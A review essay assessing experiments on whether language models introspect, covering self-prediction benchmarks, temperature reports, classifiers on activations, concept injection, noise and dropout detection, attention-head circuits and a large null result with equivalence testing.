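On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers matched its near twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The difference was significant only in comparisons with unrelated models. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

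However, this test can easily miss access that is real but noisy. Suppose a model does consult its own preferences, imperfectly, so that its answers correlate with them at $r$. If those preferences correlate with another model's at $s$, and the noise is independent of both, then its answers correlate with the other model's preferences at

$$r_{\text{other}} = r \times s.$$

With $r = 0.4$ and a near twin at $s = 0.95$, the two correlations would be 0.40 and 0.38, a difference that is hard to detect. Song and colleagues also looked for an extra advantage of being the same model, after controlling for how similar the two models' probabilities were. There would be none in this example, because a model's similarity to itself is 1 and its comparison with itself falls on the same straight line as all the others.

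A simpler result is probably better evidence against access. The models were accurate whether the researchers asked them or measured their probabilities, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs (Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model that could read off its own preferences with any precision should have been more consistent.

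### What Introspect-Bench leaves visible

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing different models, but without the extra training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a question. In the second, it predicts how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. In the third, it reads a text it has written and identifies which of several similar prompts produced it. In the fourth, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

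Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The published scores cover ten models, and a separate row labelled "Self Introspection" appears to give the average for models judging themselves. If so, the advantage comes from only two of the tasks.

| Task | What anyone can read | Models judging themselves | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word of the answer | The question | 55% | 52% |
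| Predict the decision | The dilemma | 69% | 62% |
| Identify the prompt | The finished answer | 39% | 43% |
| Guess the secret word | The clues | 94% | 95% |

Solving a clue doesn't require access to whoever wrote it, so it makes sense that the last two tasks show no advantage. The near-perfect scores on clues also leave almost no room for one.

The dilemmas look like more promising evidence of introspection, but Naphade and colleagues' own explanation of the result weakens that evidence. They compared a prompt that asked the model to predict its eventual decision with one that asked for an immediate answer. In Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may be thinking a little harder, which brings its answer closer to the one it reaches when it thinks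 at length, without having to know anything about itself. The comparison between models also doesn't include nearly identical models, so Song's objection to Binder applies here too.

### The dispute over temperature

Comșa and Shanahan counted Gemini's correct estimate of its low temperature as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature setting had caused the report through its effect on the text. When they gave the model the same prompt at a high temperature, it answered wrongly and said, in somewhat garbled English, that it didn't directly have such a parameter. A model that always said "low" would have done equally well. This does little to weaken their argument, since they meant their examples to clarify a concept, not to measure an ability.

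*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct report caused by an internal state is not necessarily introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the reading when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The person's internal state has caused their correct answer, but hardly anyone would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

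They then tested the temperature reports in two ways, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one study, the model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and judged from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, and the true temperature ranged from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. The models were judging the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined.

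In the other study, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences that they or other models had written, knowing what the prompt had asked for. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. But none did better than chance, so the tie provides little evidence about whether a model has access to information about its own temperature that other models lack.

A stronger argument comes from how temperature works. The setting takes effect only after the last layer, when the software picks a word, so it can't affect the activations until a chosen word comes back as input. A model could then detect that its sentence contains words it would have given a low probability, and its own probabilities would help it do this better than other models. But it could do so just as well when reading the sentence in a new conversation, and Song and colleagues found no advantage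 there either.

Their criterion is useful for deciding whether asking a model is worthwhile. As a definition of access, it has the odd consequence that a model would stop introspecting if someone invented an accurate, low-compute way to read its activations, even though nothing in the model had changed. A watch already measures the pulse more reliably than most people can feel it, but a person who feels their heart still has access to it.

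### Labels taken from the model's own activations

Another approach is to ask the model about a quantity that exists only in its activations, as Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The experiment uses sentences that describe everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried."

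The researcher runs the model on each sentence $x$, records the activations $\mathbf{h}(x)$ at one layer, and projects them onto a chosen direction $\mathbf{w}$:

$$s(x) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x).$$

Each sentence gets one of two labels, depending on whether its score falls in the low or the high group. The model is not given the scores or the direction. In a new conversation, it gets a list of labeled sentences and has to label another. With enough examples it does this well, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

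They took the direction from either a linear probe or a principal component. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell the wrong actions from the harmless ones. A principal component is a direction along which the activations vary especially strongly, and finding one requires no human labels.

The model could predict the probe's labels without reading its own activations, because the labels largely coincide with whether the action is wrong, which the model can judge from the sentence. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the right-or-wrong labels at random before training the probe. The resulting direction in the model's activations is arbitrary, but it still gives each sentence a definite score. A model that could read its activations could still use them to predict the labels, even though the meaning of the sentences would no longer help. Accuracy fell close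 to the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

This is strong evidence that the original success came from the meaning of the sentences, but weaker evidence that the model can't read its activations. In the 8B model, the direction consists of 4,096 numbers, and the model saw at most 499 examples. Even a statistician who could see all the activations would struggle to identify an arbitrary direction from so few. At a reviewer's suggestion, Singh and colleagues ran a version with more examples than dimensions, on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and accuracy was again low. That partly answers the objection that there were too few examples, but learning an arbitrary rule from thousands of examples in one prompt is a demanding task for a model with 7 billion parameters. Giving the same examples to a classifier that can see the activations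 would show how accurate a model could have been if it read its activations perfectly.

For the principal components, the shortcut is harder to guess. The label might reflect the sentence's topic, or just its length. Singh and colleagues didn't try to identify the shortcut. They trained a classifier on the average of the sentence's input embeddings, which are the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. This average roughly captures which words occur but not their order, and it includes nothing the model computes from them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model's own answers. Other components gave similar results.

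Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could raise or lower these scores when instructed to. But a model that has worked out that one label goes with wrongdoing can do this without introspecting, by writing about wrongdoing, so this finding has the same weakness.

### Which belief is stronger?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set a similar task in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, this time about conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. A prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, although the model has learned that he worked in Paris.

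Their measure, belief dominance, is the share of the model's internal states from which a given answer can be recovered. The researcher copies the activations from one layer and one step of the reply into a separate prompt that asks the model to talk about them, and checks whether the answer (say, "Paris") turns up in what it writes. Over a reply of $|g|$ steps in a model with $L$ layers,

$$BD(\text{Paris}) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i=1}^{|g|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\psi(\mathbf{h}_i^l, \text{Paris}),$$

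where $\psi$ is 1 if "Paris" appears and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers divided the values into three classes, gave the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to classify new cases.

Singh and colleagues again tried to work out the answer without the model. Their classifiers received only the input embeddings of two names, either the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London) or the true and the false answer (Paris and London). They did not receive the question, the false statement, or any sign that there was a conflict. The table gives their results on the original mix of cases and on a version in which the three classes are equally common, so guessing scores 33%.

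| Model and answer | Original mix: model | Original mix: classifiers | Equal classes: model | Equal classes: classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 49–50% | 47% | 49–50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55–57% | 39% | 51–54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 55–57% | 45% | 52–53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 48–50% | 41% | 48–50% |

The classifiers do at least as well in every row. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up on how common a name is, because models recall facts about well-known people and places more reliably and are harder to talk out of them.

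But this comparison is less fair than the one with principal components. The classifiers were trained on 450 cases, some of them repeated to balance the classes, while the models were given 30. The table therefore shows that the two names carry enough information to reach these scores, but not that the models relied on the names, or how the models would have scored with as many examples. Scores of 39 to 54% in a three-way choice may never have been strong evidence of access, and the classifiers' results seem to remove what reason there was to treat them as such.

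Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that when they injected a vector for the false answer, the model rated that answer as more dominant. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names alone would do the same, because the injection also alters its representation of the names.

### Why the input already contains the answer

The success of such crude classifiers is less surprising once one considers where the labels come from. If nobody interferes with a model, its activations depend entirely on its input, so $\mathbf{h} = f(x)$, where $f$ is the model's computation up to that layer. Any label that a researcher derives from the activations is then also a function of the input. In the language of information theory,

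$$I(Y;\mathbf{H}\mid X) = 0.$$

Once the input $X$ is known, the activations $\mathbf{H}$ add no information about the label $Y$. Someone with a copy of the model and enough computing power could work out every label from the text. So no task of this kind can demonstrate absolute privileged access. It can only show that the model beats an outsider with limited resources, which is why Song's criterion mentions the amount of computation required. A classifier that uses only averaged word embeddings is about as limited as an outsider can be, so if it can predict the labels, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access.

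Singh and colleagues make the same point with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations to do it, and the label corresponds to something in them, but nobody thinks the model is introspecting, because it gets the label by reading the review.

With an injection, the activations also depend on a vector that doesn't appear in the text, so someone who reads only the prompt would have to guess whether there was an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that injection experiments meet the privileged access requirement by design, but they object to the experiments for a different reason.

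### Asking a model how happy it is

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arise without an injection and also intervened on them. They had Llama 3.2 3B hold 40 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user, about everyday subjects such as planning meals or negotiating a salary. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. To compare with these ratings, they trained a probe for each state on replies the model had written under instructions that induced opposite moods, such as happy and sad.

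The model tended to give the same number every time, so the researchers used the probabilities $P(i)$ behind the answer and calculated the expected rating:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i).$$

These ratings rose and fell with the probe scores. The rank correlations were .76 for interest, .68 for well-being, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus, while random directions in the activations gave correlations near zero. Three of the four correlations were already significant after the first turn, before ratings and probe scores could both drift over the conversation and produce a correlation that way. In the 8B version of Llama, the correlations were .96 for interest and .93 for well-being, but close to zero for impulsivity and slightly negative for focus.

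Someone who only read the conversation might rate the assistant in a way that follows the probe score just as well as the assistant's own ratings do. The score depends entirely on the text up to that point, and a cheerful exchange about a holiday will probably raise both the score and a reader's estimate of the assistant's mood. The correlations after a single turn don't rule this out, because the 40 conversations had different subjects from the start. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that part of the information could come from the conversation alone. To find out how much, one could ask a different model to rate the assistant from the transcripts and check whether its ratings follow the probe equally well.

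They address this by changing the state while leaving the text alone. Adding the probe's direction to the activations moved the ratings the expected way for all four states. From the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting, the ratings for well-being, interest and focus rose by between 1.5 and 3.2 points. The text can't explain these changes, so the ratings depend partly on the model's internal activations.

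However, that route may involve little introspection. The direction comes from replies in which the model played a happy or a sad character, so adding it could make the model answer as a happy character would, with a high number. Lindsey's example of a model pushed towards saying "love" is similar. The steering result also doesn't show how much the internal route contributes in an ordinary conversation, where the text and the state agree.

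### When the insider and the outsider tie

A system may have access to its own internal states even if an outsider does as well or better on the test. A woman who feels her heartbeats and a stranger who knows the usual heart rate may report the same count. The stranger's success shows that the question can be answered without feeling the heartbeats, but not whether the woman felt hers. Singh and colleagues similarly say that their controls show the published results don't require privileged access, but leave open whether some other version of these tasks could demonstrate it.

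It helps to look at which answers are wrong, and not only at how many. Suppose a model and a text classifier each get 300 of 400 labels right. If they are wrong about the same 100 sentences, they are probably using the same clues. If the model is right about 75 of the 100 sentences that defeat the classifier, it must be using something the classifier lacks, even though their scores are identical. (That could still be a better understanding of the sentence.)

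A more direct solution is to ask about something an outsider can't guess. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as between two condos. Each person weighted five attributes by numbers drawn at random between −100 and 100. The training data included thousands of choices but never the numbers.

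In a fresh conversation, the models then stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their statements correlated with the weights that governed their choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for the smaller model. The outsiders were the same two models without the training, and their guesses correlated with those weights at .10 and −.01. General knowledge about condos evidently did not help, and the trained models could not see any earlier choices from which to infer the weights. After the models were trained to report some of their weights accurately, the correlations rose to about .75 for kinds of choices on which they had not practised reporting.

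An outsider who could watch the model make many choices would do well too, since that is how the researchers measured the weights. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training may also have given the models stored knowledge about their preferences, which they retrieve when asked, as a person can know their resting heart rate without feeling their heartbeat.

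## Is noticing a disturbance the same as knowing one's own state?

A driver can notice that a car feels wrong without knowing whether the car or the road is at fault, which wheel is affected, or what is wrong with it. Similarly, a model that reports an injected concept may have only some of four abilities: noticing that something is odd, distinguishing a change in its activations from an unusual prompt, locating the change, and naming the concept. Lindsey's success rate for Claude combines noticing with naming and doesn't measure the other two. Other researchers have tested the abilities separately, and the same model can do well at one and badly at another.

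### An injection or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues suspected that models report an injection whenever a trial is unusual in any way, so they added trials that changed only the text and left the activations alone. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi, or that sushi was the answer to everything. A model that can tell what is happening inside it should report an injected thought on injection trials but not on these text-only trials.

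In one version, the model could answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on ordinary control trials, but it also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. In the three-way version, the researchers told the model that they would inject a thought on a third of trials, manipulate the prompt on another third, and do nothing on the rest. Llama scored near chance and tended to answer "injected thought" regardless of what had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also reproduced Lindsey's result, mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported anything in either version.

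Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general. The three-way result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the prompt manipulations are visible in the text. Someone who only read the text would recognize every manipulated prompt and guess on the other trials, scoring 67%. Llama scored close to 33%, so it probably had trouble with the task itself and could have failed whether or not it had access to its activations.

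The two-way result has a similar weakness. If a model reads that a researcher may put thoughts into its mind and that it can't stop thinking about sushi, it has some reason to answer yes. It would be inferring that answer from the text, though a yes on an injection trial could still come from access to its internal state.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) raises another objection. An odd prompt changes the activations too, so a model that confuses the two may be wrong only about the source of the change. A man whose heart is pounding may not know whether coffee or nerves are responsible, but he still feels it pounding. In the extreme case, no model could identify the source. Suppose a prompt $x'$ happened to produce exactly the activations that another prompt $x$ has after an injection:

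$$f(x') = f(x) + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

All later layers would then compute the same thing, so the model would have to give the same answer to both. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that prompts with similar effects very likely exist.

Lederman and Mahowald have some evidence that larger models don't report every oddity as an injected thought. They put an unrelated word, such as "Bread", where the model normally answers "Ok" to the instructions. Any reader would find this strange, yet neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B reported an injected thought unless there was one. However, one stray word is a much milder oddity than an order to talk about nothing but sushi.

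### Detection without identification

On injection trials, the stray word was the injected concept itself, and it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In Llama, naming rose by at most 9.3 points and detection by at most 7.8. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that a model first notices a disturbance and then works out its content by other means, in this case from a word in its context.

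Their main evidence comes from the wrong guesses. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, although its share was much smaller in Llama (21.3%) than in Qwen. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept. A model with partial information about the concept might have answered "violins" when it was "trumpets". Qwen may have guessed "apple" by default, since it gives that answer with 97% probability when asked to name a word. Llama almost never does, so its "apple" guesses need another explanation.

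The timing of the guesses fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the injection layer. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model gives its default guess early unless the active vector is strong enough to push the reply towards the right word.

This evidence makes a good case that models often notice a disturbance without knowing what it is, but a weaker case that they *never* know. A model that read the concept clearly on some trials and not at all on others would also fall back on "apple" whenever it failed. When Lederman and Mahowald switched off the injection before the reply, Qwen named the concept clearly less often only if the injection had been at layer 50 or above. Switching it off made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include those where detection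 was most convincing, so an injection still active during the reply can't have been supplying the word at those layers.

Traces of the injection in the model's stored activations might instead have supplied the concept's identity. *Latent Introspection* found that such traces can distinguish the injected concept from others on a list after the injection has ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the traces may persist without the model recognizing them.

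They have also become more cautious about whether the models detect something about *themselves*. At some layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in another model, and they took this as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of their paper. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When they made the prompt about Qwen equally long, Qwen reported injections in itself about as rarely as in the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often didn't disappear.

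### Finding the altered sentence

Asking where the injection is avoids the bias towards yes. Hahami and colleagues, who had traced Llama 3.1 8B's yes answers entirely to this bias, gave the same model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into the words of one, and asked which sentence it was. The model was right 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance, but it did no better than chance when the injection was at layer 11 or later. In another test, two sentences received injections of different strengths, and the model picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

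A general bias towards "yes" can't explain these scores, because "yes" is not one of the possible answers. Nor can a preference for a particular label, because the researchers injected into each of the ten sentences in turn, so a model that always answered "3" would be right one time in ten. But such a preference can lower the score of a model that has the information.

A more serious possibility is that the altered sentence stands out, and the model would name it in reply to almost any question. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 in a version with five sentences, all 32 heads in the next layer attended most strongly to the altered sentence. The researchers conclude that the model relies on the mechanisms it uses for ordinary text, not on a specialized circuit for introspection.

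The trace that these heads pick up doesn't depend on training. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B before training, with random weights. A simple classifier using its activations was 37.2% accurate at identifying which of nine sentences had received an injection, compared with 11.1% by chance. In other untrained networks, a classifier could find some trace of a strong injection 256 tokens after the last sentence. An untrained network has learned nothing about itself, so the architecture alone must carry this information forward.

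A trained model may therefore only need to learn to read a simple trace, and its success would not be evidence that it can report on anything more complicated, such as its reasoning. But every report needs some trace to work from, and a report based on an easily read trace still depends on the internal state, just as a heartbeat that is easy to record is still there to be felt.

### Noise instead of concepts

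In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the altered sentence merely stands out. They used two kinds of random disturbance. Dropout sets a random share $p$ of the numbers in the activations to zero and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number. Neither stands for a concept, so neither should push the model towards a related word. They gave eight open models two sentences, one of them altered, and asked which one it was. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

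The researchers then kept the disturbance but asked a different question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would be right half the time. All eight models were right at least 95% of the time across a range of strengths at which they could also locate the disturbance, so they chose the altered sentence when the question called for it, not merely because it stood out.

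Most of the models could also say whether a single sentence had been disturbed. No model said yes more than 12.6% of the time when there was no disturbance. At the highest strength, most said yes to noise at least 95.9% of the time and to dropout at least 66% of the time. No model said yes more than 17.1% of the time to questions whose answer was plainly no, such as whether the sentence was in French. OLMo 3.1 32B was an exception, in that it located disturbances very well but rarely reported that one had occurred.

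Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both as the disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B answered "dropout" nearly every time, so its raw accuracy understates how well it tells the two apart. The table gives $d'$, calculated from the published rates with "dropout" counted as a yes.

| Strength | "Dropout" when it was dropout | "Dropout" when it was noise | Average accuracy | $d'$ |
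|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 95.8% | 95.6% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Highest | 99.0% | 85.5% | 57% | 1.27 |

The model's sensitivity thus rises from none to a fair amount, while its accuracy barely improves. When the researchers offered "masking" and "jitter" as the answers, the model no longer strongly favored one answer and identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern, so the meaning of the words evidently matters.

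Fornasiere and colleagues don't know how the model connects these words with the disturbances, which were not part of its training as far as the developers' reports indicate. A sentence with noise in its activations may resemble garbled text to the model, and a sentence with dropout may resemble text with gaps. If so, "jitter" and "masking" would be reasonable descriptions of the sentence, and the model could choose between them without representing anything about its own processing.

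### Gates and routers

Zou and colleagues combined noticing and locating in one task. The model sees ten words, and the researchers inject a concept into one of them or do nothing. The model must answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't take clues from its own reply.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by copying the outputs of selected attention heads between runs with and without an injection. They found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4% of all heads, that influence whether the model names a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words. "Reset" means the heads were given the outputs they would have had without an injection.

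| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection: answers "none" | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Injection: names the right position | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Injection: answers "none" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Injection, gates reset: answers "none" | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Injection, gates reset, routers given a position: answers "none" | 76% | 54% | 74% |

The researchers also gave the gates outputs from an injection into one word and the routers outputs from an injection into another. The models named the routers' word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gates' word on 3 to 5%.

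Zou and colleagues argue from these results that the reports are more than a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes such direct translation, in which information about the position would lead straight to the position's label. But when the gates are reset, the models mostly answer "none" even though the routers carry a position, so a separate step regulates whether that information reaches the answer.

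That is good evidence for two steps, but not for a model that represents its own state. A burglar alarm can have two steps without representing its own state, with one circuit that triggers the alarm and another that shows which window is open. The researchers also chose the gate heads because these heads shift the answer towards or away from "none", so it is no surprise that they do. It is more impressive that the same heads worked for new concepts and labels. Zou and colleagues compare the routers to heads that retrieve information from long texts, which suggests that the routers may not be specific to introspection. One could check this by asking the model which of the ten words, if any, names a color, and seeing whether the same gates and routers produce the answer.

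Zou and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. The models then found the right position on fewer than 7% of trials and named a position about as rarely as they did without an injection. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to concepts and not to disturbances in general.

The comparison is uneven, however, because they selected the 300 concepts that models located best but didn't filter the random vectors. Models in other studies locate random disturbances well. Half of the injections in Rubin's localization test were random vectors, and OLMo's overall score of 89.6% means it located at least 79% of them. That test didn't offer "none" as an answer. Random vectors may therefore leave a trace that a model can use when it has to choose a position, but that doesn't open the gates when it can answer "none".

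### Does introspection require a second-order process?

Singh and colleagues would not accept even a perfect score on their three-way test as proof of introspection. They consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient, because a model computes everything from its activations and may need no special machinery to answer a question about an injection. They reserve the term "introspection" for a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. They argue that behavior alone can't show that such a process occurred, because the claim is about how the system arrives at its answer.

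They ask for evidence that the two processes can vary independently, and they point to three findings about people. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at judging when their own answers are right. Disturbing certain regions at the front of the brain can impair people's confidence judgments without impairing their performance. The two processes also produce different kinds of error, with wrong answers coming from one and misplaced confidence from the other.

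They are right that privileged access isn't enough. A thermostat in a locked room has a temperature reading that nobody outside has, but it doesn't introspect. Their claim about behavior is less convincing, because the first of their three findings is itself behavioral. That finding doesn't prove that a separate process exists, but it makes one more likely, and similar results from a model should count the same way. Evidence about mechanisms also needs interpretation. Macar and colleagues traced a detection circuit in Gemma in some detail, but Singh and colleagues still consider the findings compatible with simple anomaly detection.

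The gate experiment comes close to the kind of evidence they want, because resetting the gates suppresses the report while the routers still carry a position. However, the task involves no behavior apart from the report. An injection that also changed the model's answer to an ordinary question would be a closer match. If resetting the gates then stopped the report but didn't affect the changed answer, the report would depend on a process that the behavior doesn't need.

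Whether human introspection would pass depends on the kind being tested. Judgments of confidence seem most likely to pass, given the findings about the brain. People's explanations of their own choices do badly, as Nisbett and Wilson found with the stockings. Some hold that people understand themselves by interpreting their own behavior, in which case there may be no dedicated inner process. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this view and criticize only claims that models have such a process.

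Feeling one's heartbeat would fail the strict standard even in a person who detected every beat, because the brain is representing the heart and not one of its own computations. The volunteers who received isoproterenol could report that their hearts were pounding without knowing whether the drug was responsible. A model that notices and locates a disturbance, but can't name it or tell where it came from, is in much the same position. Its introspective access, if it has any, is more like interoception than knowledge of its own thoughts.

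## If a model reports nothing, is there nothing to report?

A test can miss a real ability as well as credit a false one. In the two-choice heartbeat task, people who feel every beat clearly still fail if they feel it at a moment that matches neither series of tones. A language model could fail in a similar way if its activations carry information about a change, but the wording of the question, the answer format or a high threshold for saying yes keeps that information out of its reply. The activations may also carry the information in a form that the model has never learned to use. Researchers who only count answers can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a model that has nothing to report.

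### Eight models and 78,000 measurements

The most detailed negative result comes from Ferrara's Open-Weight Masked Introspection framework, which appeared in August 2026. Ferrara tested eight open models from seven developers, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and collected over 78,000 measurements. Each trial starts with an ordinary benchmark question, for instance in arithmetic or general knowledge. While the model reads it, the software zeroes, scales, replaces or adds noise to the values of one internal component, such as the residual stream at one layer. The model must then say whether its computation changed and how confident it is.

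Ferrara compares these answers with those from three other kinds of trial. On control trials, which Ferrara calls shams, the software alters nothing. On observer trials, an unaltered copy of the model receives only the visible text and answers the same question about the altered model. On trials of the third kind, the software applies a random direction that should disrupt the model's output as much as the real alteration does.

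Other researchers usually give random vectors the same length as the real ones. Ferrara objects that a random direction of the same length tends to do less damage, so a model could tell the two apart just by how disturbed it is. To match the damage, one compares the model's next-word probabilities before an alteration ($p$) and after it ($q$):

$$JS(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum p\log\frac{p}{m}+\frac{1}{2}\sum q\log\frac{q}{m},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

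This quantity is zero if the probabilities are identical. The researcher adjusts the strength of the random direction until its average matches that of the real alteration.

Ferrara's main score is the AUROC, the chance that a random altered trial scores higher than a random control trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, it depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

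$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{H-F}{2}.$$

The AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and control trials, which means the models output "yes" about 14 more times in 10,000 altered trials than in 10,000 control trials.

### How small an effect does this rule out?

An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect is absent. With few trials it may miss a large effect, and with thousands it may detect a trivial one. The effect here is trivial but significant, because the 95% confidence interval for $d'$ (0.0017 to 0.0062) excludes zero.

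An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than some margin $\delta$. It combines two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the AUROC is as high as $0.5+\delta$ and one against the possibility that it is as low as $0.5-\delta$. Both have to succeed. Ferrara doesn't choose the margin in advance, but calculates the smallest one that the data would support:

$$\delta_{\min}=(\text{AUROC}-0.5)+z_{1-\alpha}\cdot SE,$$

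where $SE$ is the standard error and $\alpha$ the accepted risk of a false conclusion. At the 5% level, this gives 0.11 percentage points, and at the 0.01% level 0.15.

The bound is much tighter than the experiment justifies, because it allows only for sampling error. It leaves out pairs in which the software couldn't parse an answer, which happened more often after an alteration. Counting these trials as showing no sign of a change lowers $d'$ from 0.0039 to −0.122, a shift of roughly two percentage points of AUROC and over ten times the bound. The result is therefore uncertain by whole percentage points rather than tenths of one, though the negative $d'$ is no reason to conclude that the models detect alterations in reverse.

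The 11,216 pairs also come from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. None of the other six had more than 88 usable pairs, and two had 12 or fewer. The random control matched the damage well for Qwen, overshot by about 40% for Mistral, and only had a fixed length for the rest. As observers, Ferrara used only fresh copies of the tested models, the weakest of three kinds in the design. (This matters less for a negative result, since no model beat even these.)

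Some of the models did respond to the random direction, as the share of trials on which they reported a change shows:

| Model | Targeted alteration | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 29.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 71.1% |

GLM-4-9B reported a change on 4 of 88 control trials, so its $d'$ for the random direction against control trials is about 1.4, not far below the figure for Claude Opus 4.1 and injected concepts. Ferrara interprets these rates as a response to disturbance in general, not to the altered object. That may be right, or the random direction may push the model towards answering yes. A factual question with an obvious "no" answer could have tested for this. Either way, "no ability" is too strong a summary for GLM-4-9B, because its reports did change under a different disturbance, even though they did not reflect the changes that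 Ferrara targeted.

A second set of 19,520 measurements on three models extended the null result to attention heads, other kinds of component, and layers 8 to 31. It didn't include the earliest layers, where Llama 3.1 8B had been best at locating injected concepts in the experiment by Hahami and colleagues.

### Could the test have found anything?

A null result means little if the test would have missed a real ability. Ferrara therefore trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. It was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 control trials, for a $d'$ of 5.15. This is the highest score possible with 100 trials of each kind, because the correction for perfect scores replaces 0% and 100% with 0.5% and 99.5%. The results are also consistent with true error rates of 3%, which would give a $d'$ of about 3.8.

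Such a positive control has the same purpose as the version of the Phase Adjustment Task in which people align two series of audible tones. It shows that the questions, answer format and scoring can detect a clear signal when a respondent has one and knows how to report it, but not that an ordinary model has such a signal.

Ferrara used linear probes to tell altered from control trials. At the altered layer, they were 95.8% accurate in Qwen and 75.0% accurate in Mistral, where chance is 50%. At deeper layers, including Mistral's last, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara concludes that the information is available where a report would have to form, and that the failure occurs between that point and the model's written output.

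The last step is a little too strong, because the probes read an average over all the tokens in the prompt. A model computes its next word from the last layer's output for the final token alone, and nothing later in the computation uses that layer's output for the other tokens. A trace in those other outputs is real but comes too late to influence the answer.

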